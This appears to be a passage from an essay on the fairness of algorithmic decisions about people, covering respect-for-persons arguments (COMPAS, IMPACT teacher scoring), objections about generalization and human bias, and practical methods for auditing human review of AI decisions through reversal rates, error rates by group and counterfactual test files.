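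Some philosophers think a procedure can wrong people even when it doesn't change their result. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. They argue that even if Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, the court failed to respect him, because he could not understand how the program had evaluated him and use that understanding to make his case.

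Rubel and colleagues base their wider argument on people's ability to decide what matters to them and live accordingly. Respecting that ability means treating people on terms they could reasonably endorse. The researchers apply this test to IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., used to score teachers. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent in 2010 and 5 per cent the following year. Much of the score depended on students' test results, which also reflect poverty and illness.

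A teacher could reasonably accept being fired for bad teaching, but not on the basis of an unreliable score or one lowered by something outside their control, such as a classroom without air conditioning. People can also put up with a crude rule more easily when little depends on it.

This claim is narrower than saying everyone deserves a human who will consider them as a whole person. A formula can pass the test even when a manager who decides on a hunch would fail it. The original bonus rule seems to fail because it treats three months of illness as three months of poor sales. The corrected rule might pass without any human involvement.

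Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Schultz (2026) argues in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* that justice requires treating people as free to form and revise their own aims, and that predicting their behaviour with an algorithm is incompatible with this. Schultz adds that involving a human doesn't help if the human's only reason for a decision is the algorithm's output. But a judge who refuses bail because a defendant will probably flee is also making a prediction, so the objection to prediction applies to human judges too. Schultz's point about reasons is stronger, because when a judge can give reasons of their own, the defendant can respond to them.

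A common reply to all such arguments is that every decision involves generalizing. A manager who raises a sales score because of sick leave relies on general beliefs about how illness affects sales and how the employee would otherwise have performed. On this view, treating someone as an individual only means using more facts about them, and at some point extra facts aren't worth collecting.

The reply is right that nobody can judge a person without generalizing, but that doesn't refute the argument by Rubel and colleagues. A generalization can rest on what the person did, or it can hold them responsible for what others did, as when the grading algorithm judged students by how earlier students at their school had done. People who know about a generalization can also dispute it, for example by pointing out that their sick leave fell in the slack season. A decision maker can still use general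 rules while basing them on people's own conduct and telling people about them so they can dispute them.

The other main objection is that people can be biased in how they consider context. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In a 2009 study that Stratton and colleagues describe, teachers in England gave Black pupils and pupils from poor families lower assessments than their test scores warranted. However, the wider research on teachers finds mostly small and inconsistent effects.

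This is a strong argument against unchecked discretion. It is a weaker argument for ignoring context, because an organization can write foreseeable circumstances such as sick leave into its rule and apply the rule to everyone. Somebody still has to judge unforeseen circumstances. Those cases are the hardest to check for favouritism because there are few similar cases to compare them with, and neither side of the dispute has a very good answer to that problem.

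People's stated preferences are relevant to whether a procedure is fair, but they don't settle the question. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about decisions on insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four settings, and valued people's ability to understand context and consider factors that numbers don't capture.

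Rubel and colleagues, however, are concerned with what people could *reasonably* endorse, which presumably requires knowing how a procedure works. The US job seekers who valued a human choosing among applicants already screened by AI might change their minds if they learned that nobody reads the applications the AI screens out. Fairness ratings should therefore count for much more when people know what a procedure does, including to those it rejects, than when they know only that "a human is involved."

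### What to measure besides ratings

Green proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify the decision in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after public review. The evidence could come from a trial, and the agency could keep collecting it afterwards. A private employer could do the same.

The reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer changes, is easy to count but can mislead. A rate near zero may mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is really checking it. A high rate doesn't prove that the review is good either. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could adjust the estimates changed 63 per cent of them and made the predictions slightly worse overall.

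To interpret the reversal rate, an employer needs an independent panel to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the AI's decision or the reviewer's. Suppose an AI rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them appeal, and the reviewer reverses 20 rejections. The panel finds that 25 of the 50 rejections were wrong, and that the reviewer corrected 15 of these but also reversed 5 that were right. The appeals have reduced the number of mistakes from 25 to 15, made up of 10 the reviewer missed and 5 new ones. The panel should also sample the 950 people who didn't appeal. If only 4 per cent of their rejections were wrong, another 38 mistakes remain uncorrected.

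Evaluators need to compare error rates by group, because an acceptable average can hide a high error rate for one group. If an employer wrongly rejects 20 of 200 qualified men and 10 of 50 qualified women, the overall error rate is 12 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. Daish and colleagues describe a standard called equality of opportunity, which requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of being selected. A stricter standard, equality of odds, also requires that unqualified people in each group have the same chance of being selected.

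An employer should calculate these rates before and after human review, since a reviewer may reduce the total number of errors but add a bias. It should also calculate them for people with unusual circumstances, such as those who have been on long leave. Missing context is most likely to harm these people, and standard comparisons by sex or ethnicity can easily miss them.

An employer can test whether the context people submit makes any difference by deciding 500 past applications again without their personal statements. If only two decisions change, either the statements contained little that mattered or the process ignored them. Adding an invented but clearly relevant fact to some of the applications, such as three months of sick leave, would help the employer tell which.

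The employer should also add irrelevant details, such as a shared hobby, and change the applicants' names, neither of which should alter the result. An AI can process both versions of a file separately, but a human reviewer would remember the first, so each version needs a different reviewer. Reviewers also disagree about identical files, so the employer has to measure that disagreement first and count only changes in the result that exceed it.
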